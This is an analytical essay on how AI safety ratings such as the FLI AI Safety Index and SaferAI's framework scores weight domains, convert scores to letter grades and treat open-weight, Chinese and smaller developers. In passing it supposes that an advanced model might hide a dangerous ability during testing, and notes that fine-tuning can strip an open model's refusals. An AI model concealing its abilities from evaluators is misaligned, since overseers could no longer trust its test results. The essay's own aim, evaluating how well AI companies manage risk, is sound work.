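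Dropping Current Harms lifts xAI from seventh place to fifth, above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because xAI has an F in that domain and the other two each have a C-. This result is somewhat uncertain because each letter grade covers a range of scores. Calculations from the published totals put xAI between 0.64 and 0.78 without the domain, Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. xAI is certain to overtake both only if its F represents an average below about 0.3.

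The top of the ranking depends much less on the weights. No company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain, so no set of weights can put another company above it on the letters. FLI says that OpenAI leads Risk Assessment, where it and Anthropic both have a C+, but that lead must be smaller than 0.4. OpenAI could come first only if Risk Assessment made up more than half of the total. In every domain, OpenAI's letter grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, which is higher than that of any of the six companies below it.

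The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is the least reliable result in the table. Z.ai leads by 0.01 overall, but it doesn't have a higher letter grade in any domain, and Alibaba Cloud has a higher one in governance (D- against F). Z.ai must have had slightly higher averages in some domains where both companies received the same letter. FLI could resolve the discrepancy by publishing the domain averages or calling the result a tie.

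The weight of Current Harms also affected the ranking in the previous edition. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 grades, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies with a score of 1.17, despite an F in that domain. If scores are calculated from the letter grades, doubling the domain's weight would have dropped xAI to last place. The published totals confirm at least that Meta, which ranked sixth, would have passed xAI.

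The OECD recommends that raters test such changes themselves and publish each rank with its range. In its worked example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, Finland ranks first under all five weighting methods, while Norway ranks from fifth to sixteenth. In FLI's ranking, calculated from the letter grades, dropping or doubling the weight of any one domain leaves the first four places unchanged and reorders only the companies below them. With published ranges, readers would know to trust Anthropic's first place and to ignore the order of the companies in fifth, sixth and seventh.

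### Present harms against catastrophic risks

Raters weight risk areas differently because they disagree about which dangers matter most. AI Lab Watch and SaferAI concentrate on catastrophes, such as biological attacks or a loss of control over AI systems. FLI gives a sixth of its total score to harms that have already happened, and this choice makes a clear difference to its grades.

| | Current Harms | Average of Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety |
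|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.7 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.0 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 1.77 |
| Z.ai | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| Meta | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 |

One argument for weighting catastrophes heavily is their size. Stelling and colleagues add that some could be irreversible, so companies could not learn from accidents as airlines and nuclear operators did. Courts, journalists and legislators can respond to a wrongful death and make another less likely, but they might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic.

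One argument for giving present harms more weight is that they already have victims. In a December 2025 release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, a member of its panel, cited documented psychosis in long-term chatbot users. There is also better evidence about such harms than about a catastrophe that has not occurred. FLI thinks its own domain for present harms probably understates them, because benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects on education, users' independence of thought and the concentration of power.

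Multiplying probability by severity is not enough to set the weights, because informed people's estimates of the probability of a disaster differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Suppose a company's products contribute to 20 deaths a year, and the company might also cause a disaster that kills ten million people. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and present harms are a small part of the total. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll falls to one death a year, and present harms make up most of the total.

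Even an agreed probability would not be enough to set the weights. A weight determines how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another, so it should depend on how much harm one more point in each domain prevents. One of FLI's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If the reviewer is right, a heavy weight on catastrophic risk would make the ranking depend on differences that barely affect the danger. The low grades would still be worth publishing, because readers would learn from them that no company has a credible plan.

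The dispute would matter less if companies that were careful about one kind of danger were also careful about the other. Across FLI's nine companies, grades for Current Harms have a correlation of about 0.74 with the average of the other five domains, but this is almost entirely due to the top three companies. Among the other six, the correlation is about 0.05, so a company's Current Harms grade is almost no help in predicting its other grades. Six companies are a very small sample, but they show no sign that one domain can substitute for another.

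The difference may have a technical reason. One reviewer argued that the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, happened because models were too eager to please users or follow malicious instructions. A company could fix those faults and still be unable to control a model that pursued its own aims.

Experts on AI have no special authority to decide how much a present death should count compared with a possible future one. The OECD suggests that experts set the weights within a subject, by dividing 100 points among its indicators, but that ordinary voters set the weights between broad goals, such as economic and environmental ones. FLI could at least ask its panellists to divide 100 points among the six domains and publish the results. If the points for Current Harms ranged from 5 to 40, readers would learn that the equal weights conceal a disagreement among the panellists.

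### Domain scores without a total

A rater can avoid weighting the domains by publishing a score for each one and no overall score. The OECD describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single figure captures something real and attracts the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who object that its weights are arbitrary.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a practical reason to favor combining scores. It wants to make companies' practices comparable so that reputational pressure counteracts the pressure to put profit first, and a ranking does that efficiently. Few newspapers would print a table of 54 grades, but AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) introduced the July edition with Anthropic's first place.

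But grades in a single domain can also attract press coverage. Fortune (2025) called the Existential Safety grades perhaps the most glaring result of the December edition and focused on the companies' Ds and Fs. This is weak evidence that FLI could do without a total score, because it is only one article and the index it covered also had a total.

The critics' best example is Anthropic. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls it a contradiction that the top-ranked company is also the one that FLI's reviewers criticised for "questionable military engagements". A reader could not guess this from Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 or from its domain grades, since its B- in Current Harms is the highest in that domain. The domain combines benchmark results, privacy, incidents and military work, so its grade can hide a failure just as the overall score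 can.

Readers may also misinterpret a total score. For example, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business customers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

AI Lab Watch's readers had the same argument about percentages in general. Under Stein-Perlman's announcement, one commenter praised the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to base scores on guesswork. Habryka, who helped design the site, replied that without numbers readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the table shows them where companies differ most. This is a good defence of the category scores, which can serve that purpose without an overall score. Raters can also omit scores entirely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the frameworks contain and leaves readers to judge them.

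Without a total score, companies would quote whichever domain made them look best. OpenAI, for example, could advertise that it came first in Risk Assessment. Many readers would average the columns themselves, which would weight the domains equally without anyone having justified that choice.

On balance, I would publish the domain scores without a total and state which conclusions hold under any reasonable weights. For FLI's July edition, the conclusions would be that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in that order, and that all three are far ahead of the rest on most subjects. A rater that needs a headline figure could publish two, one for present harms and one for catastrophic risks. xAI would then rank fifth on catastrophic risks and share last place on present harms, which is more useful to know than its overall rank of seventh.

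## Absolute standards and comparison with peers

A company can rank first in a safety rating and still be unsafe, because its competitors may be worse. An absolute scale scores each company against a fixed standard, so every company could pass or every company could fail. A relative scale, such as a ranking, scores each company against its peers. Grading on a curve is also relative, since the best student gets an A whatever the quality of the work.

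FLI asks its reviewers to use an absolute scale, and in July 2026 Anthropic received the highest score, 2.66, which is a C+. If FLI had instead given Anthropic an A (4.0) and raised every other score in proportion, OpenAI would have received a B+, Google DeepMind a B and Meta a C-. The evidence and the ranking would be the same, but readers would think the leading companies were doing well.

### Where an absolute standard comes from

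SaferAI's 65 criteria follow a 2025 risk management framework by Siméon Campos and others, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Because this standard comes from outside the AI industry, it would not drop if all AI companies became careless. Stelling and colleagues call it an "aspirational benchmark" and do not claim that AI companies can reach it today. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to offer as much assurance as other high-risk industries do.

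A standard from aviation could be too high for AI, since airlines had decades of accidents to learn from. It could also be too low, because an advanced model, unlike an aircraft, might hide a dangerous ability during a test. Stelling and colleagues give this as one reason AI may need more foresight than older industries.

SaferAI scored only AI companies, so its results don't show how companies in other industries, such as airlines, would do on similar criteria. If a well-run nuclear operator scored 60%, Anthropic's 34% would look better than if the operator scored 95%. SaferAI could find out by scoring such an operator. The top of its scale is also vague. A framework that covered every criterion excellently and comprehensively would get 90%, and the last ten points are for the "highest possible standard".

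The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relies on its reviewers' sense of what is adequate. According to its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the grading scales use "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", so that expectations don't vary with a company's size or country. The grades for safety frameworks and the reviewers' comments together show what the letters meant in practice.

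| Grade | Company | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| B- | Anthropic | The most detailed framework, with thresholds, risk tiers and outside reviews, but a weakened pause commitment |
| C+ | OpenAI | A safety advisory group that leaders can override |
| C | Google DeepMind | Sound security levels, but no clear decision-maker and no audit |
| C- | Meta | Strong threat modelling, but weak coverage of chemical and biological risks |
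| D | xAI | Some useful thresholds, but nobody with defined authority to act on them |
| D- | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No framework, but dedicated safety teams |
| F | DeepSeek, Mistral | No framework |

The table gives a fair idea of what separates a D from a C, but it is less clear what an A would require, because no company earned one. FLI's recommendations offer some clues. They include measurable thresholds, independent audits, clear authority to stop a release, and pause commitments that don't depend on competitors. In their rubric, Alaga and colleagues describe an A as the "gold standard" and an F as "substandard".

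Reviewers do not always keep to a fixed standard. They judged Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results "stronger than expected", but expectations depend on reputation, so a better-regarded company might have received less praise for the same results. By contrast, the reviewer who called Anthropic's plan for avoiding a loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate" applied an absolute standard, since a plan can be the best in the industry and still be inadequate.

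For existential safety, the standard depends partly on what a company is trying to build. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) noted that although companies expected to achieve artificial general intelligence within a decade, none scored above a D for planning how to keep it safe. The next edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), asked each company either to present a credible plan for controlling such systems or to make clear that it did not intend to pursue them. This standard seems fair because it demands more of companies that take bigger risks, and a company without a plan can still meet it by changing its goals.

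A rater could also take its standard from the law. Laws go through a public process, and companies have to obey them whatever they think of the rater. FLI summarises the relevant laws for its reviewers, but only as background. In December 2025 it concluded that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards such as the EU's Code of Practice, citing, for example, the lack of independent oversight and measurable thresholds.

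However, the law is often less demanding than it sounds. The provisions of California's Senate Bill 53 listed on FLI's risk-assessment sheet require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could comply by saying so. The EU's Code is more demanding and includes model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". But this part of the standard is relative, because the state of the art is whatever the best developers and researchers currently do. If the leading companies stopped improving their tests, the requirement could stop rising.

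### SaferAI's peer ceiling

SaferAI also compares companies with their peers. Stelling and colleagues take the highest score any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion and combine these scores using their usual weights. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 51%, which they call the peer ceiling.

Dividing a company's score by 51 turns SaferAI's absolute scale into a relative one.

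| | Score | Share of the ceiling | Missing points that peers have earned | Missing points beyond the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 67% | 17 | 49 |
| Median | 18% | 35% | 33 | 49 |
| Cohere | 8% | 16% | 43 | 49 |

Anthropic's 67% means that its framework earns two-thirds of the points it could get by copying the best commitments of its peers. The figure does not measure how safe Anthropic is or how close its framework is to being adequate. The conversion also does not change Cohere's position relative to Anthropic, which scores about four times as much on either scale.

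The imaginary company would have a risk committee like G42's, a responsible officer like Anthropic's, an advisory group like OpenAI's and emergency drills like Nvidia's. Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works at one company may not work at another. The ceiling is also based only on what companies have promised to do.

Like any relative standard, the ceiling depends on who counts as a peer. Suppose developer Alder scores 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria, and developer Birch scores 20% and 60%. The ceiling is the average of the best score on each criterion, (80 + 60) / 2, or 70%, and Alder's average of 50% is 71% of it. If a third developer, Cedar, joins with scores of 10% and 100%, the ceiling rises to 90% and Alder drops to 56% of it, although Alder's own scores are the same.

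Something similar could happen in SaferAI's ratings. In December 2025, FLI credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. SaferAI does not score Z.ai, and the 12 companies it does score all got 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. The ceiling on that criterion is therefore zero, which might make the practice look unrealistic. The ceiling would rise if Z.ai published a framework that included this policy and SaferAI scored it.

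The ceiling varies a great deal between SaferAI's four dimensions.

| | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 28% |

The last ceiling, 28% for risk analysis, is probably a mistake. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be right only if no company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension. But Meta has the highest score for risk tolerance, which is part of that dimension. The true ceiling is therefore likely to be above 28%, and the overall ceiling above 51%. If the risk analysis ceiling were 40%, for example, the overall ceiling would be 54%, and Anthropic's score would be 63% of it instead of 67%.

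### From scores to letters

A rater that publishes letter grades has to decide where each grade begins. FLI lists values for its grades, such as 4.0 for an A and 3.7 for an A-, and the usual American scale continues down to 0.7 for a D-. The published scores suggest that FLI rounds overall scores down to a grade, as it apparently does with domain averages. Rounding down fits all 24 overall grades in the tables of the last three editions, while rounding to the nearest grade fits only 11. In December 2025, for instance, DeepSeek's 1.02 was a D and Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 was a D-, although both scores are closest to a D.

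The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have created some confusion about its own scale. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026), the web version of the July report, lists values only for whole letters, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The table below compares the published grades with two alternatives. The last column gives each company the highest whole letter it has reached.

| | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter | Whole letters only |
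|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

One, three or five companies fail, depending on the rule for converting scores to letter grades. The choice of rule affects FLI's argument that inadequate safety is a global problem, which relies on one company each from the United States, China and Europe having failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) repeated the point. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would fail, and the same scores would seem to show a European problem. The problem may well be global, but the scores are better evidence of that than the number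 of Fs.

OpenAI's grade shows how a small change in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI fell from 2.31 in December, a C+, to 2.28 in July, a drop of 0.03. The table in FLI's July report lists the new score as a C and marks the grade as having fallen. The report's text gives it as a C+, but its letters for the other companies match the table, so the C+ is probably a slip, perhaps left over from December. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11 over the same period, but both kept their letters, and the table doesn't mark their grades as having fallen. If four reviewers graded a domain and two of them had each graded OpenAI one step higher, say C+ instead of C, its overall score would have risen by 0.025 and it would have kept its C+.

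Anthropic scored 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 in three editions over a year, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-. No company scored above a C+, which FLI takes as a sign that even the best are far from meeting adequate safety expectations. But with another 0.04, Anthropic would have earned a B-, and the panel's criticisms would be just as serious.

Letter grades also carry a meaning from school that raters may not intend. FLI calls an F a failing grade, so readers may assume that a D- is a pass. Z.ai received a D- overall, although it has no safety framework and got an F in three of the six domains. FLI plainly doesn't consider this adequate. It could prevent the misunderstanding by asking its reviewers for the lowest score they would accept from a company building the most capable models, and publishing that score beside the grades.

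### The best of a poor field

A relative scale suits readers who have to choose between companies. An engineer with offers from Anthropic and xAI needs to know which is more careful, and a standard that neither meets won't help much. A relative scale also doesn't require the rater to know what perfect safety practice would look like. Comparison also makes excuses harder. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company makes a commitment, others can less easily claim that it is impractical or premature.

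A relative scale gives a high rating to the best company even if that company is dangerous. Because one company always comes first, a legislator deciding whether to let companies regulate themselves would learn nothing from that result.

Relative scores also stay the same when every company's standards fall by the same proportion. If every framework lost half its points on every criterion, Anthropic would drop to 17% and the peer ceiling to 25.5%, but Anthropic would still score 67% of the ceiling. This is a realistic concern because some companies' commitments already depend on what competitors do, and a relative rating would give them little reason to keep their standards if competitors lowered theirs.

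Rating companies against their peers can also discourage them from sharing safety methods. A company that shares a good method helps its competitors catch up, which lowers its own relative score unless the rater gives separate credit for sharing. Sharing does not lower a company's score on an absolute scale.

### Asking for what nobody knows how to do

The main weakness of an absolute scale is that it can put nearly every company near the bottom. Of the 54 domain grades in FLI's July edition, 18 are Fs, 18 are in the D range, 12 are Cs and six are Bs. Meta and Mistral both have an F for existential safety, although reviewers welcomed signs that Meta had begun to take extreme risks seriously and found Mistral the most dismissive company. Because an F covers a wider range of averages than any other letter, a company with an F can make real progress without its grade changing.

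A harder objection is that the standard may be impossible to meet. Stuart Russell, who has served on every Future of Life Institute (FLI) panel, said in 2024 that no company's safety work provided a quantitative guarantee of safety. He added, in comments FLI published, that the current approach of training huge opaque models on vast amounts of data might never support one. If that is right and an A required such a guarantee, no company could earn the grade by working harder on the models it builds now.

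Whether it is unfair to grade companies against a standard that none can meet depends on what the grade is for. If it assigns blame, a company shouldn't lose marks for failing to do what nobody can do, although it can always avoid the danger by not building the model. If the grade describes how well a company controls the danger, the lack of a known solution is no reason to raise it. Similarly, people can refuse to fly in an unsafe aircraft without blaming the engineers, if nobody knows how to make it safe.

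The objection also applies to far fewer criteria than readers might infer from the low scores. SaferAI's median for measures against loss of control is 6%, but companies have a good excuse here because researchers don't yet know which measures would work. They have less of an excuse for failing to look for unknown risks, because researchers have published methods for identifying them. Eight of the 12 companies scored 0% on this criterion and the other four scored 10%. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. The objection doesn't apply at all to promising not to suppress outside evaluators' findings, since that requires no research.

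Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in a young field, since other industries have had decades to develop their practices. If the field's youth were the main cause, companies should score much higher in areas where they can borrow from those industries. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits, while methods for measuring the risk of a new AI model are still under development.

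The peer ceilings fit this explanation. The published ceiling is 75% for governance and 28% for risk analysis, and the gap would still be large if the risk analysis ceiling were somewhat higher. Stelling and colleagues infer that governance may have an adoption problem, in which good practices exist but few companies use them, whereas risk analysis may have an innovation problem, in which the practices don't exist yet.

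The typical company's scores do not fit an explanation based on youth. The median is 20% for governance, where companies could copy existing practices, and only slightly lower, at 17%, for risk analysis, where they would have to invent them. Microsoft and Amazon are old companies with established corporate governance, but they score only 24% and 22% for governance. Youth may explain why nobody has a reliable defence against loss of control, but it doesn't explain why nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, or why xAI and Google DeepMind removed specific commitments they had already written.

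Even where the field's youth does explain a low score, the score is no less worrying. A young field that may not get the chance to learn from its worst accidents has reason to move more slowly, and a rater that lowered its standard because the field is young would hide that reason from readers.

Raters can keep a demanding standard and still be fair about what is possible. SaferAI could label each criterion as already met by some company, achievable with a known method that no company uses, or dependent on new research. Cohere could then see that it can gain up to 43 points by copying its competitors, and readers could see which of the remaining 49 points depend on new research.

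## One set of criteria for open-weight, Chinese and smaller developers

Raters apply the same criteria to every developer they cover, but a criterion can require very different things of different companies, and whether a company can meet it depends partly on what kind of company it is. At OpenAI, protecting model weights from theft is expensive daily work. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its best model, so it has no need to protect them from theft after release.

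Some criteria do not apply to every company. For example, a company whose models produce only text has no AI-generated images to mark. Other criteria apply to every company but take a much bigger share of a small company's budget. A human uplift trial, for instance, costs roughly the same whether the developer has 100 employees or 10,000. Others assume one country's way of governing. American companies often sign voluntary pledges, while a Chinese company may instead follow a state standard on the same subject.

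If a criterion does not apply to a developer, a low score on it is not evidence about safety either way. If the criterion applies but is expensive to meet, a low score is accurate, because an untested model is just as dangerous whether or not the developer could afford to test it. If the company does what the criterion requires but calls it something else, the rater has misread the evidence.

### Full marks for having no images to mark

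In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks on watermarking. Eight of those 14 make no models that produce audio or images, and for such companies Wang and colleagues "default their score to 1". This default gave Anthropic four of its 24 points.

Default credit helps weak companies most. Suppose a company earns a share *e* of the points that apply to it, and *k* of the *n* indicators do not apply. Full marks on those *k* indicators change its score from *e* to

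[*e*(*n* − *k*) + *k*] / *n*,

which is a gain of *k*(1 − *e*) / *n*. Anthropic earned 20 of the 26 points outside watermarking, so the four free points add 3.1 percentage points to its score. Inflection earned only seven of the 26, and the same four points add 9.7.

| | Published score | Without watermarking, for companies that make no audio or images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 76.9% |
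| Google | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 26.9% |

Anthropic's lead over Google shrinks from more than three points to a fraction of a point, and Inflection is no longer tied with Adobe and Stability AI. The rule can also penalise a company for having a product. Stability AI did not get the point for marking audio, while Amazon did because its Nova model does not produce audio.

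The weight-security indicators caused a similar problem. Palantir scores 36.7% in the paper's text but 47% in its table, because the table includes three default points for securing model weights. Those points lift Palantir from a tie near the bottom to a place above Cohere.

Meta, by contrast, scored zero on all three indicators, although it was releasing the weights of its Llama models at the time and the White House commitment covered only proprietary and unreleased weights. Leaving out these indicators would raise Meta's score from 66.7% to 74.1% (20/27), just above Microsoft's. That would be too generous, because Meta still had weights to guard before each release, and a thief could have taken a model that Meta had decided to withhold.

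### What an open-weight developer can still control

Once weights are public, a developer cannot guard them, see what people do with their own copies, or stop them from training away the model's refusals. FLI praises OpenAI for regularly reporting malicious uses it has disrupted. DeepSeek and Mistral can't do this for downloaded copies, but both also run chat services where they can watch for misuse as OpenAI does, so a rater can fairly score them on how they monitor those services.

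FLI also has an indicator on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. A closed developer can offer fine-tuning on its own servers and keep its filters running. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had all released the weights of their frontier models, and FLI found no tamper-resistant safeguards on any of them. In the same domain, however, FLI credits companies for downloadable weights under user privacy, because a hospital can then run the model without sending patients' data to the developer. Both judgements are reasonable, but they give a reviewer opposing reasons for grading the same decision, and the published letter grade doesn't show which reason the reviewer favoured.

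Benchmarks can make open-weight developers look safer than they are. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests that break regulations or company policies. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 94%, the highest of the eight models tested and a point above GPT-5.5. But it was tested as Z.ai supplies it. Someone planning to misuse an open-weight model can first fine-tune it to stop refusing, so its refusals protect the public less than the same refusals in a closed model.

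Low scores for open developers could therefore reflect a biased rubric or a real danger. When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, its deployment category favoured companies that kept their best models private or offered them only through their own servers. A critic from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, objected that the category seemed to penalise open release itself, which was not clearly harmful at the time. The critic added that Meta was already weighing the risks of open release against its benefits, since it had held back image and video models because of deepfakes.

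One person who had given feedback on the site at first thought the critic was wrong, because the category also accepted companies that had named a risk-assessment result at which they would stop releasing weights. After looking more closely, they agreed that the category was flawed. The rest of it required particular safeguards immediately, so a company with an excellent release policy and a harmless model would still lose points. The suggested fix was to give credit for a credible plan to add the safeguards once models became powerful. Stein-Perlman accepted the criticism but doubted that the change would affect any company's score. Another participant worried that companies could then earn points just by saying they would do something.

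The criticism was fair for models that could do little harm, but it has weakened as models have improved. Meta's own tests put Muse Spark, without safeguards, in the company's "high risk" tier for chemical and biological threats. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and it kept the weights private. If it had released them, users could have removed many of those safeguards. DeepSeek did release the weights of V4 and can't recall the copies, and FLI found no published tests of V4 for such risks. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment reflects a real gap, because outsiders can't tell from what it has published whether V4 belongs in a similar tier.

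An open-weight developer has to do its most important safety work before release. It can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as Anthropic and Meta do with their "helpful-only" versions. It can also announce in advance which test result would stop it from releasing the weights. A rater can grade both steps the same way for open and closed developers.

Releasing weights is also different from being open about how a company works. In the 2025 FMTI, the five open-weight developers averaged 50 and the eight closed ones about 35, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the open group leads in every domain. But Wan and colleagues point out that the open group splits in two. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30. Selling mainly to businesses seems to matter more to a developer's score than releasing weights. Without IBM,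 AI21 and Writer, a closed developer that also sells mainly to businesses, the remaining open and closed developers both average about 30.

Companies also switch between open and closed releases. The FMTI classifies the flagship models of Meta and Alibaba as open and Mistral's as closed, but by mid-2026 FLI's evidence indicated that Meta's and Alibaba's were closed and Mistral's was open. Raters would do better to label each release, rather than each company, as open or closed.

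### Chinese rules in place of voluntary pledges

The summary of Chinese regulation that FLI gives its reviewers sorts rules by how much force they have. The strongest are national laws and ministry rules, which require companies to file their algorithms with regulators, carry out security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Recommended technical standards are not binding, but companies tend to follow them because regulators use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Draft rules can also change behaviour, because companies prepare for them early. City and provincial AI laws mostly promote the industry, and a company that ignores them is more likely to lose subsidies than to be fined.

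A company in this system has less reason to publish its own pledges, which FLI suggests is part of why Chinese companies make so few. FLI doesn't say whether a company is more likely to keep its own promise or to follow a government standard that is still a draft. One clear advantage of a binding rule is that a company can't withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment.

But a rule can stand in for a pledge only if it covers the same danger.

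| Subject | Chinese rules in FLI's summary | Can they replace a company's own pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | A binding national standard that the government enforces | Yes, for services in China |
| User privacy | Binding limits on collecting and keeping users' data | Partly |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No binding national rule; a draft standard in Shanghai and national guidance | No |
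| Control of highly advanced AI | National guidance and leaders' speeches | No |

FLI credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with watermarking because the national standard requires it, without describing what each company does. Companies don't always obey such rules. In 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity agency found that Z.ai's Qingyan app had collected more information than users had authorised. The case also suggests that regulators check compliance, whereas outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks most voluntary pledges. But the labelling rules apply to service providers, so text from a copy of DeepSeek's model running abroad may carry no label.

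The rules on dangerous capabilities are much less extensive. Shenzhen requires developers to assess high-risk applications in advance, but Z.ai is based in Beijing, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Zhejiang. Shanghai's draft standard includes deception, self-replication and helping with biological weapons among the abilities a model might have, but its guidance on what developers should test concentrates on cyberattacks.

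The grades fit this pattern fairly well. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms, where binding rules exist, while all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment and for existential safety. FLI says each company's rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment, not independent safety leadership. It also describes a strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI as "complete passivity."

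That criticism is fair for existential safety, where companies have no binding rule to follow, but it is a weaker reason to discount Chinese companies' practices in general. FLI notes that Western companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and no reviewer marked the frameworks down for that in their published comments. A label that Chinese law requires should earn full credit if a document that Californian law requires does.

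Some of FLI's other indicators depend more directly on Western institutions. Three of the ten in the information-sharing domain concern a G7 reporting scheme, the EU's Code of Practice and the pledge from the 2024 Seoul summit. None of the ten concerns the closest Chinese equivalent, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed these in December 2024, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). FLI quotes the commitments on its safety-frameworks sheet, but only for reference. Signatories agree in general terms to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk fields and to disclose their safety measures. This is much less than a framework with its own danger thresholds, but it is comparable to the Seoul pledge and could be counted alongside it.

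A rater can also treat results from the same test differently depending on how the company presents them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. FLI recorded the score but said it was not related to risk assessment. When Anthropic ran CyberGym on Claude Opus 4.7, FLI listed the test among the company's cyber-risk evaluations. Anthropic deserves more credit because it compared its result with other models' and drew a conclusion about the risk, but Z.ai's score is still evidence about a dangerous ability in a model whose weights anyone can download.

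### Chinese assessments and evidence in Chinese

Chinese researchers have done some of the work that FLI could not find at Chinese companies. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, published a risk management framework as a template for developers. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, such as making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents. The laboratory then tested frontier models in seven risk areas and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The laboratory cautions that one-off tests can't capture the effect of a model's help over a long period.

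*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is another evaluation of frontier risks, led from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Yi Zeng, a co-author, also sits on FLI's panel. Outside tests like these can help a rater judge how dangerous a model is, but the developer deserves credit for them only if it ran them, paid for them or acted on the results.

Since FLI graded Z.ai, the company and Concordia AI have published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of its eight contributors are from Z.ai. It appeared in November, five months after FLI stopped collecting evidence, so it could not affect Z.ai's D- for frameworks. FLI's next panel will have to decide whether Z.ai has committed to following the framework or has only helped to write a proposal for the industry.

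Raters usually score what they cannot find as zero, and a search in English can easily miss a policy published only in Chinese. Security assessments submitted to a regulator may be thorough but unavailable to outside raters. FLI's summary explains the law to reviewers, but those who don't read Chinese still depend on the documents that FLI's staff found and translated. A rater could ask Chinese-speaking researchers to repeat the search independently, and could send each company its evidence sheet in Chinese for corrections.

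Benchmarks avoid part of this problem, because outsiders can put the same questions to every model. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark covering risks such as violence, fraud and harassment, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98, the highest of the eight models, and DeepSeek's V4 scored 0.80, second from last. Such a wide gap between two Chinese companies is a reason not to treat Chinese developers as a group.

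### Small developers and the cost of compliance

Stelling and colleagues assess only safety frameworks, which reduces the disadvantage of a small budget because a small team can write a framework for far less than a programme of tests costs. The three lowest scores still went to companies well behind the leaders in AI: the American start-up Magic (11%), the South Korean internet company Naver (10%) and Canada's Cohere (8%).

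Lack of money doesn't explain these scores well. Microsoft scored 7% on risk identification, the same as Naver and Cohere. G42, which had SaferAI's help, scored 24%, higher than Meta and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that a company outside the leading group can write a comparatively strong framework with expert help, but it shows little about what such companies can do alone. SaferAI could offer the same help to Magic, Naver and Cohere, and ask outsiders to score any framework it worked on.

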